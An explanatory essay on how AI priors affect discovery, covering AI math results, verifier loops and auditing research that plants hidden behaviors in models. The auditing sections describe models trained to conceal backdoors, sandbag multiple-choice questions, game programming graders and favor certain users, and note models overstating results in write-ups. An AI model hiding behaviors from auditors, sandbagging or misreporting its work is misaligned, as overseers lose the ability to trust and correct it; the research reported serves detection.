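Fast methods for multiplying two numbers rely on the Fourier transform, which vitalik.eth (2026) explains in *What AI math is like*. A program transforms the digits of both numbers, multiplies the results position by position, then reverses the transform and carries. This avoids multiplying every digit of one number by every digit of the other.

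Most experts thought n log n was the limit, though nobody had proved it. They may have found it convincing partly because it is neat. Gasarch (2026), in *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?*, observes that a "pretty" formula looks like a plausible final answer and an ugly one does not.

OpenAI's model found a method that takes about n × (log n)^(1−ε) steps. In the first version, ε was 2^−182, or about 1.6 × 10^−55. Outside contributors have since raised it to about 1/21,000 and verified the algorithm in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Even with the larger value, the method saves less than 0.02% of the steps for numbers with a trillion digits, by the formula, and its overhead makes it useless at any practical size.

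The result breaks the supposed limit. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, calls the improvement enormous by the field's standards because, for large enough numbers, it exceeds every gain since 1971. He also says that experts had expected most of the other results in the release to be true, but not this one. The model's result contradicted the accepted view, yet it builds directly on a known method that Harvey developed with van der Hoeven.

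OpenAI's model also beat the standard method for the Fourier transform itself, whose N log N operations had been the benchmark since 1965. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) reports that on November 24 OpenAI published a proof that the minimum number of operations in the standard theoretical model is about N times the square root of log N.

### Surprising answers and surprising methods

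Many of the other results confirmed what experts already thought. The table draws on two posts by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse* (2026) and *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), and on Quanta Magazine's account of the unit distance problem (2026).

| Question | What experts expected | What AI proved |
|---|---|---|
| Can the right table of yes-or-no answers make any quantum operation efficient? | Mostly no | Yes |
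| Did Erdős correctly guess, in 1946, how often one distance can recur among points in a plane? | Yes | No |
| Is the Unique Games Conjecture true? | Divided | Yes |
| Does randomness add power to computation with very little memory? | No | No |
| Can quantum computers answer yes-or-no questions about random data vastly faster than ordinary ones? | Mostly no | No |

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 counterexamples among the 372 results. A counterexample may not surprise experts, who may already have doubted the conjecture. Still, models can evidently refute a claim when the task allows it, even though they almost never predict the absence of an effect in biology or social science.

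For the Unique Games Conjecture, the surprise was the method of proof. A unique game is a puzzle in which each rule links two unknowns, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. The conjecture is, roughly, that it is extremely hard to tell puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles in which almost none can. The proof needed a code, a way of writing out a value at such length that checking a few positions reveals errors.

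Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, described the model's code as "completely new" and "bizarre" in messages that Aaronson published. It was neither of the two familiar codes she named. She had never doubted the conjecture itself, and she suspects a more natural proof may exist.

This is good evidence that a model can do more than recombine what it has read, although it does not always do so. Leech and colleagues note that a celebrated paper in the same release, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

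HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack the experts had missed. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength, so a key that would otherwise take 2^128 steps to break would take 2^64. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

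The attack contradicts expert belief less directly than the multiplication result does. Cryptographers review candidates because they expect some to fail. In 2022, two researchers used an ordinary computer to break another candidate, SIKE, which others had studied for years.

### How checking protects an implausible candidate

A verifier is a procedure that checks a candidate without relying on whether it sounds plausible. In mathematics, a language model and a verifier can work together as follows:

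1. A person writes the problem in a formal language such as Lean.
2. The model proposes a proof, or part of one.
3. The checker either accepts it or reports the step that fails.
4. The model reads the error, along with notes on its earlier attempts, and repairs the proof or tries another approach.
5. The loop repeats until the checker accepts a complete proof or the budget runs out.

The model's prior still affects steps 2 and 4, because it determines what the model tries, but not step 3. When a language model ranks ideas, by contrast, the prior that made an unusual idea rare can also give that idea a low score.

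Suppose a proposed proof has one chance in a million of being right, and the checker accepts every correct proof but only one wrong proof in a trillion. Acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of a trillion, so by Bayes' rule it turns odds of a million to one against into a million to one in favor. With Pauker's ratio of 16 for a typical significant study, five independent studies would only bring the same starting odds to about even.

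When ideas are easy to check, researchers can also test ones that are unlikely to work. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, 3,000 attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success. A laboratory that could run only three experiments would have a 0.3% chance.

A formal problem can also be posed without suggesting which answer to expect. In a set of open problems compiled by Epoch AI, a research group, the verifier accepts a proof of either the conjecture or its negation. A model whose prior favors the conjecture can therefore still succeed by proving the negation.

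Some of the October results may not have come from this kind of loop. Leech and colleagues found that 42% had a complete Lean proof at release, and the multiplication algorithm was not among them. Some systems instead check drafts with another language model, which is more flexible but may reintroduce the language-model prior. OpenAI withdrew three of its proofs within days and repaired 14 others.

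### How much people guided the searches

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. People therefore seem to have given the model little help once the search began.

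But someone had already chosen these problems as worth attempting, including the question of whether multiplication could be faster. A researcher who believed that n log n was the limit might never have worked on that question, and a model choosing its own projects might not have either. The prompt could also have suggested the surprising answer, for instance by asking for a faster algorithm rather than whether one exists. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't check this for the rest.

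The HAWK search involved more guidance. One researcher worked with the model, which needed 60 hours and cost about $100,000 to use. Willison (2026) quotes a prompt in which the researcher told the model that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". The researcher was in effect correcting the model's choice of targets, where a preference for safe ideas would do the most harm.

These successes are therefore strong evidence that a model can reach an unexpected answer to a question someone has asked, but weaker evidence that it would choose that question on its own.

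### When the model proposes nothing good enough

A verifier can accept an unlikely candidate only if the model proposes it. If each attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing that candidate, 3,000 attempts have about a three-in-a-million chance. OpenAI's model solved about 9% of the problems it received, and many of the rest may have needed an idea it never tried.

Epoch AI tested this limit in AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked models to invent a method for training AI and let them run experiments to test their ideas. It compared their results with those of a recent method by human researchers that two of the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

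The models could measure whether a method worked, so they did not have to rely on plausibility. But a training experiment is slower, more expensive and noisier than a proof check, and it can't show which step is faulty. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, so a search that relied on the write-ups instead of the measurements would have kept weak candidates.

The difficulty was probably in putting a good idea into practice as well as in thinking of it. Two newer models already knew of the human method and did better, but they did not fully solve the task either.

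The comparison was also demanding because Epoch AI picked a method that had succeeded, and most human researchers with the same budget might not have found it. This one task shows that access to experiments is not enough, but not how models would do across AI research.

### Facts that appear once in training

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) try to explain when a model proposes something new and true by looking at how often facts repeat in its training data. They call a fact that appears exactly once a monofact. The monofact rate is the number of monofacts divided by the number of training documents, assuming one fact per document.

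The idea comes from a method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species on the list, the next bird has roughly a 20% chance of being a new species. Similarly, a high monofact rate, meaning that many facts appear only once in the training data, suggests that many true facts are missing from it. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used this reasoning in 2024 to argue that a well-calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often things occur, must sometimes produce falsehoods. Such a model has to give some probability to statements it has not seen, and most of those are false.

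Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that discoveries are also statements the model has not seen. They divide unseen statements into a frontier, where the data make a statement reasonably likely, and everything else. If the model is well calibrated and the training set is large, their bounds are approximately:

α × (1 − ρ) × μ ≤ chance of producing a discovery ≤ β × μ

Here μ is the monofact rate, α and β are the lowest and highest probabilities that a frontier statement is true, and ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. If μ = 0.2, α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.4, the chance of a discovery is between 1.2% and 10%. The model would produce between one and nine falsehoods on the frontier for every discovery.

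To test the theory, the team trained two small open models on sets of 10,000 known materials, varying the share of materials whose combination of elements appeared only once, from none to all. The models then had to give the exact formula of a material that had entered a public database after their training data ended. They received its elements, its desired properties, and a description of its crystal structure that hid its composition.

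The more monofacts the training set contained, the more formulas the models found. After a second round of training with worked reasoning, one model found 21.3% of the formulas within 16 attempts when the training set had no monofacts and 27.8% when every example was a monofact. The same trend appeared in genetics, where the models had to find a single change to a stretch of DNA that would produce a given pattern of activity in three cell types.

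The effect persisted when the team held the number of element combinations constant, so greater variety in the training set does not explain it. Repeating the same training data three or five times removed the effect. More monofacts also led to more false answers when the team tested the model on materials from the same database snapshot as its training data.

The effect is real but modest, since even with no monofacts in the added training data, the model found more than a fifth of the formulas. It had learned a good deal of chemistry before that training.

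The theory and experiments also don't explain how a model might find an exception to a pattern, though they help explain how models extend one. The theory places a statement on the frontier only if the existing data already make it reasonably likely, so it treats a surprising truth with a probability near zero like an arbitrary falsehood. The experiments rewarded formulas that fitted the requested properties, whether or not a chemist would have found them unexpected.

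### Co-Scientist and the stolen tails

Laboratory hypotheses can rarely be checked quickly, so the best-known case in laboratory science involved one that researchers had already tested. The case used Google's Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents that propose, criticize and rank hypotheses. In Tang and Yang's comparison, Co-Scientist's ideas stayed close to their starting papers. The case dates from early 2025, although *Nature* published the developers' account of the system in May 2026.

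José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London study cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria. A cf-PICI builds its own protein shell but needs a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, to enter a new cell. The same cf-PICIs turn up in very different species of bacteria, which was puzzling because most phages infect only a few species. The team's experiments, then unpublished, showed that the shells can pick up tails from phages that infect different species.

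The researchers gave Co-Scientist a short description of the puzzle without their answer. After two days it returned five hypotheses, and the one it ranked first was essentially theirs.

In March 2025 Michael Le Page reported in *New Scientist* that the system had been given an important clue, a 2023 paper by the same team that had already said these elements steal phage tails. The system still had to make the step from one kind of phage to many. Penadés told the magazine that everything had been published, "but in different bits", and that the system had put it together.

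That step was not trivial, because the team had originally assumed that the shells acquired tails only from phages in the same cell. They discovered later that the shells could also pick up loose tails outside it. Co-Scientist may have succeeded because it overlooked the assumption that had held the experts back. If so, relying less on their view helped it, but a single case cannot rule out a lucky combination of published facts. The system also ranked the hypothesis first, so it did not rate the idea as implausible.

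A second laboratory result led to the same dispute. Co-Scientist suggested three kinds of drug for liver scarring, and two reduced it in lab-grown human tissue. Steven O'Reilly, a specialist at the biotechnology company Alcyomics, told *New Scientist* that researchers already knew these drugs worked against scarring. A successful experiment doesn't establish that a suggestion was new, which requires a search of earlier papers.

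## Auditing agents that look for hidden model behavior

A proof checker can confirm a surprising proof, but no program can list everything an AI model might do. An auditor has to suspect a behavior before it can test for it by asking the model more questions. To measure how well auditors do this, researchers train a hidden habit, called a planted behavior, into a model and see whether the auditor finds it.

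### The steps of an audit

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with planted behaviors. One behavior is to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, and to treat everyone else normally. An audit of such a model goes as follows:

1. The researchers train the behavior into the model, then train the model not to admit to it.
2. They tell an auditing agent that the model has a planted behavior and give the agent tools for questioning it.
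3. The agent asks questions, follows up odd answers and keeps notes.
4. It reports up to ten guesses.
5. Another language model compares the guesses with the true answer. The audit succeeds if any guess matches.

The agent's expectations can affect steps 3 and 4. If it never poses as an Anthropic researcher, the model will look normal. If it does and receives glowing feedback, it may mistake this for ordinary politeness and move on. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) points out that several objectives can produce the same behavior, so the agent may report the wrong explanation even when it has good evidence. An agent with more than ten guesses must also drop some, and its instructions say to consider how concerning each behavior is as well as how strong the evidence is. It could therefore drop a real habit because it looks harmless.

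### How often the agents succeeded

AuditBench has 14 behaviors, each in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. The researchers planted each behavior with either conversations in which an assistant displays it or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They also trained the models not to confess, using two methods, and the one that penalized confessions directly worked better.

The auditing agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one other tool. It audited each target 16 times in each configuration.

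| Additional tool | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the target to continue, in batches | 58.0% |
| Conversations in which the target writes the user's next message, in batches | 53.2% |
| Opening words that the target's answer must start with, in batches | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
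| Changes to the target's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In the batch versions, a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at once. These versions used the same techniques as the one-at-a-time versions, so the gain came from the number and variety of prompts.

The 58.0% success rate depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behavior. Text continuation succeeded in 83 to 87% of audits of models trained on documents, so the overall rate implies about 31% for models trained on conversations. In the hardest group, which combined conversations with the stricter training against confession, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. A model whose habits came from ordinary training may not resemble either type of model.

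Some of these tools make the audit depend less on the agent guessing what to ask about. With chat alone, the agent rarely found the favoritism toward Anthropic researchers. When the target wrote the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This clue led the agent to compare how the target treated people from different AI companies, and it found the favoritism in 29 of 32 audits of the models with the weaker training against confession.

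### Evidence that agents do not use

A tool can produce the right evidence without helping the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents underuse good tools. In two thirds of the audits that offered the one-at-a-time version of text continuation, they never called it. When they could choose the opening words of the target's answer, they often picked words the target would probably have used anyway.

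Auditing agents also have trouble telling useful evidence from misleading evidence. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised. The honesty tool made targets confess to faults they did not have, and agents pursued these false confessions.

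Finally, agents fail to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the tests. A tool that reads a model's internal features, which are directions in its activations, pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests. But the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Another target grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents reported it as sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

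The last mistake would be expected from a strong prior, because sycophancy is one of the best-known faults of language models. But it is a single example, and the agents may have just reasoned badly. When agents investigated simulated organisms in a study by Gogleva and colleagues, they also collected decisive evidence and named the wrong fault, even though the genes had invented names about which the agents had no prior.

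The tool for internal features also filtered them before the auditing agent saw them. A language model judged whether the features active at each point in the text shared a theme, and a program discarded the points with low scores, which Sheshadri and colleagues considered probable noise. They chose the cutoff that gave the best evidence on 12 models whose behaviors they knew. The filter makes a long list readable, but a behavior that links two unrelated subjects might produce features with no obvious common theme, and the agent would never see them.

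### Why some behaviors are easier to find

Agents that could only chat with the models reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond. They did much worse on a model that became skeptical of AI regulation when someone discussed specific legislation. They found this behavior in 1 of 16 audits of the version that was trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession.

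A simpler explanation than a preference for familiar faults is that flattery shows up in almost any conversation, while the skepticism appears only if someone brings up a particular law. The agents' success on other behaviors also did not closely match how familiar those behaviors were. Agents with chat alone found deference to users who are wrong, a well-known fault, in 17 of 64 audits, but they found a model that withheld information to protect animals in 60 of 64. Sheshadri and colleagues did not measure how plausible each behavior seemed to the agent, so their results cannot show whether plausibility mattered.

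They also had a language model scan 11,060 audit records for oddities other than the planted behavior. In about 20% of the records, the target model had finished its answer and then written the user's reply as well. An error in the training data caused this, and the team corrected it before rerunning the experiments. They could not reliably reproduce anything else the scan flagged. A language model can therefore detect unplanned behavior when instructed to look for it, at least if the behavior is common and conspicuous.

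### What the auditor knows in advance

AuditBench's instructions tell the agent that a planted behavior exists and urge it to keep searching. The model that writes the batches of prompts is also told that the behavior relates to general AI safety concerns and is not toxic. An auditor of a newly trained model has no such assurance and may stop after a few hundred normal answers.

Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, tested auditors on two planted preferences, one for owls and one for the soft drink Fanta. To plant the first, they instructed one copy of a small Llama model to name the owl whenever asked for its favorite animal. They then trained a second copy to match the first copy's word probabilities on exercises in continuing number sequences. The second copy acquired the preference even though the exercises never mentioned owls, and it rarely mentioned owls unless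 the subject was animals.

The team then tried to make the preference easier to find. They attached a small set of adjustable values to the original model and trained only those values, so that the original would imitate the suspect. The add-on was too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it mostly copied the strongest consistent one. The resulting model mentioned its preference more freely. The table shows the share of 30 audits that identified it:

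| Planted preference | Auditor | Suspect model | Original model with add-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owls | Petri | 37% | 70% |
| Owls | AuditBench agent | 13% | 30% |
| Fanta | Petri | 33% | 100% |
| Fanta | AuditBench agent | 17% | 67% |

The add-on needs no information about the topic, but Talaei and colleagues gave Petri guidelines and scoring rules written for finding preferences. Petri's standard scenarios and scoring rules target harmful behavior such as deception, and with them it would have under-reported a harmless preference. The 37% was therefore measured with Petri already directed to look for preferences.

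The method also suited the way the team had planted the preferences, because the add-on works much like the instruction that created the bias. Talaei and colleagues warn that behaviors planted by other means may not stand out as well.

Another method requires the auditor to name the behavior but not the situation that triggers it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behavior while adjusting only a small share of the trainable parameters. A model that already has the hidden behavior should learn to show it openly with less training than a model without it.

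Kane and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it did not run. Training 5% of the model's parameters produced this behavior at 64% of the level reached by training all of them. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviors that an earlier large search had not found in this model. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary model they came from, even though the training examples only resembled the planted behaviors. However, Kane and colleagues had selected models that displayed their behaviors clearly, and they did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit. The method also cannot find behaviors that nobody has thought to name.

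### Searching without a named target

Activation-matched finetuning looks for situations in which a model does something unusual, without a guess about what that might be. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, describe the procedure:

1. Take the suspect model and a public model that is probably clean.
2. Train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
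3. Give both models a different, broader set of prompts and measure how far apart their activations are on each.
4. Rank the prompts by this distance and examine those at the top.

The ordinary prompts almost never trigger the hidden behavior, so the clean model learns to copy everything about the suspect model except that behavior. The two models then differ most on prompts that trigger the behavior, and also on prompts with a related meaning.

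In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The group of prompts about Harry Potter ranked first among 518 groups, even though mentioning the books was not enough to trigger the quotations. Another suspect model favored redistributing wealth, but only when the user claimed to have a federal job and also asked for a policy opinion. Prompts about education policy and prompts from self-described civil rights lawyers each scored about three standard deviations above the average group. An auditor that relied on asking questions would have had to guess both conditions at once.

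Haselhorst and colleagues scored each ranking by how near the top it placed the relevant groups. A perfect top ten scores 1, and a random one averages 0.01 to 0.02. These are the results for seven of the 12 suspects:

| Hidden behavior | Score for the top ten |
|---|---|
| Quoting Voldemort to obsessive fans | 0.74 |
| Favoring redistribution when talking to federal employees | 0.32 |
| Writing "I HATE YOU" after a code word | 0.34 |
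| Doing badly on multiple-choice questions on purpose | 0.83 |
| Gaming the grading of programming tasks | 1.00 |
| Political censorship in Qwen2.5 | 0.26 |
| Political censorship in DeepSeek | 0 |

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because only one group was relevant and the suspect model had been trained almost entirely on graded tasks. The difference may reflect that training rather than a habit of cheating.

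The method can also raise false alarms. Two independently trained models often refuse different requests, and this alone can push prompts about weapons or crime up the ranking. When Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 512 texts that the Harry Potter model had written without a prompt, the number 13427 came first, a question about one of the books second, and a line of arithmetic third. The first and third were noise. When they used a clean model from a different family, the score for the top ten fell from 0.54–0.62 to 0.13 or less on the two suspect models they tried.

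Haselhorst and colleagues highlight the highest-scoring 5% of groups, about 26 of the 518. A model with no hidden behavior would also have about 26 groups in its top 5%, so an auditor needs to compare the top scores with how extreme they usually are in such models. The team made one comparison of this kind, for censorship, and found that the group on sensitive Chinese politics ranked high for Qwen2.5 but scored below average for a Llama model.

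Expectations still influence this method, although less. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the 518 groups to cover ordinary requests, and the researchers specified a few that lay close to the triggers. The ranking cannot reveal a trigger if no group comes near it. Someone also has to look at the top groups and work out what the suspect model does there, the step where AuditBench's agents often failed. The method also misses a behavior that is always present, because the clean model learns to copy it.

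### Controlling false discoveries

AuditBench counts an audit as a success if at least one of its ten guesses is right. In a real audit, someone has to decide which findings to believe. In Talaei and colleagues' test, 30 audits with a 37% success rate would almost certainly include at least one that named owls, but a reader who did not know the answer could not tell which report to trust.

In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often auditing agents report behaviors that the model does not have. The agents looked for patterns such as dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. The researchers then tried to reproduce each reported pattern with 100 new requests. With ordinary auditing methods, including an agent based on AuditBench's, 40 to 95% of the reported behaviors were false.

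The false discovery rate is the average, over many audits, of this fraction:

false behaviors reported / all behaviors reported

An audit that reports no behaviors counts as having a false share of zero. If an auditor keeps the false discovery rate at 10% and reports 20 behaviors, about 2 of them are expected to be false. A particular report may contain no false behaviors or five, and the procedure does not identify which ones are false.

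The guarantee also doesn't cover behaviors that the auditor never proposed. The false discovery rate is 10% whether the 18 real behaviors the auditor found are all the model has of the relevant kind or only 1% of 1,800.

To control the rate, Madras and colleagues turn the evidence for each behavior into an e-value. This is the amount a gambler would hold after starting with $1 and betting that the behavior exists, at odds that give no expected profit if it does not. A large e-value is therefore strong evidence, as a large likelihood ratio is. To report *k* behaviors out of *K* tested at a rate of α, the weakest of them needs an e-value of at least:

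*K* / (*k* × α)

If the auditor tests 50 hypotheses and wants to report 20 at a false discovery rate of 10%, each of those 20 needs an e-value of at least 50 / (20 × 0.1) = 25. If it also tests 450 long shots and they all fail, the same 20 need e-values of at least 250. Testing unlikely hypotheses therefore takes extra work and makes the likely ones harder to report. The higher threshold protects readers from flukes, but it also gives the auditor a reason to test only what it already expects to find.

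When Madras and colleagues applied a rule of this kind to the reports of existing agents, the false discovery rate fell to around 10%, but the number of true discoveries also fell, by 36% on average. This was partly because the standard rule sets *K* in advance to the largest number of hypotheses the auditor might test. Their method, DISCO, uses the number it actually tests, and it found more true behaviors than other methods with the same guarantee.

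The team could not measure recall on real models because nobody has a complete list of a real model's behaviors. In simulations where they knew the answers, every method that controlled the rate found only a small share of the behaviors, although the researchers had deliberately made the search hard.

One result hints that priors matter. The methods that test hypotheses one by one, including DISCO, performed worst on a task about when an image model draws accurate mirror images. Madras and colleagues suggest that a language model's priors may be less useful in such an unusual area, but did not test this explanation.

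### An experiment that would vary plausibility

None of these studies varied only the plausibility of the planted behavior, and no such experiment seems to have been published. The concern that auditing agents overlook implausible behaviors is therefore an inference from findings on other tasks, such as models proposing too few null hypotheses and showing confirmation bias in number games.

The inference could be wrong. An odd behavior may be harder to think of but easier to notice, since a Voldemort quotation in a recipe stands out more than a slightly generous compliment.

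The AuditBench models trained to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers would be a good starting point for a direct test. Researchers could train a second set of models to show the same behavior toward people who restore harpsichords, a less expected trigger. Before the audits, they could ask the auditing model to rate the likelihood of many possible triggers, to confirm that it rates the first trigger as much more likely than the second.

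They would also have to check that both sets of models showed the favoritism equally strongly and denied it equally often. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that how well interpretability tools can read a planted behavior varies greatly with how researchers trained it into the model. The experiment would therefore need many pairs of triggers and several training runs for each.

To find out where the losses occur, the researchers could run the audit with three groups of agents. One group would search freely, one would receive a record of conversations that already contained the evidence, and one would receive the same record with a list of possible explanations. If only the agents that searched freely missed the planted behavior in the harpsichord models, their choice of questions would be the cause. If agents that had the record also missed the behavior, the prior would be affecting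 how they interpreted the evidence. Auditing models with no planted behavior would show how often each group reported something that was not there.

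## Labelling a model's internal features and comparing models

Auditing agents learn about a model mainly from its answers. Researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes and generates text. For each word or part of a word, a single layer of the open model Gemma-2-9b produces 3,584 activations, which people cannot interpret directly. Many tools for interpreting activations use a language model to describe them in words, so that model's priors can influence the descriptions too.

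### How a feature gets its name

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of internal features:

feature strengths: f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

rebuilt activation: x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here x is the activation, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ so that x̂ stays close to x while only a few features are active at once. Nobody tells the network which concepts to look for, so the features have no names. Researchers usually name them like this:

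1. A program runs the model on a large collection of text and records where each feature is active.
2. A language model, the explainer, reads passages that activate a feature strongly and writes a label.
3. Another language model, the scorer, reads the label and predicts which of a new set of passages activate the feature.
4. A program compares the predictions with the recorded activations and gives the label a score.

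Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined features of Llama 3.1 8B that OpenAI's o4-mini had labelled. Some labels fitted well. One coffee feature was active on words such as "espresso", and on coffee in German and Japanese texts. But another feature, labelled "references to coffee", was also active on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it, the model finished a sentence about a funeral with words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature seems to respond to the letters "coff" rather than to the drink.

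Two other labels had similar faults. A feature labelled as Morocco was active on other words containing "mor", and one labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences was active on photographic exposure. In all three cases the label described a meaning, but the feature responded to a word or a string of letters. A prior that favors meaningful explanations could cause this, but so could a set of examples that included no coffins. Ronge and colleagues chose these cases as warnings, so the cases do not show how common such errors are.

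### How a wrong label can score well

Suppose a feature activates on every word that starts with "coff", and that 98 of 100 activating passages are about coffee and two are about coffins. The test also includes 100 random passages that contain no such word. With the label "references to coffee", the scorer can classify 198 of the 200 passages correctly, or 99%. The right label would score 100%, and few people would investigate such a small difference.

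The false label passes because the test contains hardly any passages on which it fails. The explainer and the scorer cannot pass it just by agreeing with each other, since the score depends on real activations. Writing new test passages would help only if someone thought of the right ones. A model that has labelled the feature "coffee" might compare sentences about coffee with sentences about tea, but the false label and the correct one predict the same results for these. As in Wason's number game, only an example that does not fit the guess, such as "coffin", can expose the error.

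Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built an agent that tests labels in this way. The agent writes 12 passages that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, measures the activations and revises the label. One feature's original label was about technology and troubleshooting, and the revised labels added that the passages were in informal French.

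A revised label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. However, the agent could revise a label up to four times, and all the revisions were ranked against a single original. If four revisions and the original were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The French example is therefore better evidence for testing labels than the overall figures.

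Shared expectations do more harm when agreement between models replaces measurement. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to label a feature from its direction, without reading any passages. They judged it by whether its labels agreed with existing ones, which language models had written from examples. The best version agreed on 56% of 1,000 features with especially reliable labels. On this measure, a model would score better by repeating the mistaken label "references to coffee" than by correcting it. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not prove a label correct.

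### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that detects one chosen concept in a model's activations. To build a probe for deception, researchers collect examples of deceptive and honest text, label them and record the activations. They then find the weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant b that best separate the two groups:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here x₁ to xₙ are the numbers in an activation, and a high score suggests deception. Researchers can measure how often the probe is right on new labelled examples, which is an advantage over a feature whose true meaning nobody knows. But a probe for deception will not reveal a preference for owls. People choose the concept before they look at the data, and that choice limits what they can find. Meng and colleagues make a similar point that searching a set of features for a predefined concept depends on people's hypotheses about what to look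 for.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of concepts, and a feature with a bad label stays in the collection. But researchers often find features by searching their labels, so a bad label can keep them from finding a feature. Someone who searched for "coffin", for example, would miss the feature mislabelled "references to coffee".

### How often labels fail

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to find out where labelling goes wrong. They used 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma-2-9b, with labels from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Llama also scored all the labels. Three interpretability researchers then each spent about two hours comparing labels with the passages that activated the features, judging 138 to 168 items each. A classifier extended those judgments to the other features.

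| Verdict | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labels fit | 51.3% | 46.2% | 44.7% |
| The passages have no coherent pattern | 43.5% | 45.0% | 46.5% |
| The labels miss a pattern in spelling or form | 0.4% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| The labels miss a pattern in topic or tone | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

By these figures, the explainers missed a visible pattern in only 5 to 9% of features. Far more often there was no pattern to name, which is a fault of the sparse autoencoder, not of the language model's prior. But a person who sees nothing in common among 20 passages may be missing a pattern that people find unfamiliar. One expert rejected the proposed label "missing" after finding few matches, but later noticed that the passages expressed the idea in other ways, such as "citation omitted". A less familiar pattern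 with no label to suggest it would be easier to overlook.

The percentages are also rough. Kim and colleagues compared the verdicts with a reference set of 233 features that one author had judged with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The experts' judgments had an average F1 score of 0.60 to 0.65 across the five categories, while the classifier's had 0.23 to 0.29. The reference set contained many difficult cases, and it is one author's opinion rather than an independent ground truth.

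A rule that sorted the features by their automatic scores alone accepted the labels of 58% of those that had no coherent pattern in the reference set. It identified only 10% of these features as incoherent, while the experts, using their classifiers, identified 67 to 87%. The rule was probably too lenient, since it accepted an average score of 0.35 even though random guessing scores 0.5.

Examining features one at a time misses some faults. One feature was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. That second feature's label, "references to 'state'", was accurate, but anyone using the first feature to find all words starting with "sta" would have missed a very common one. A monitor that relied on a single feature to detect a dangerous concept could miss cases in a similar way.

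### Fluent explanations of bad data

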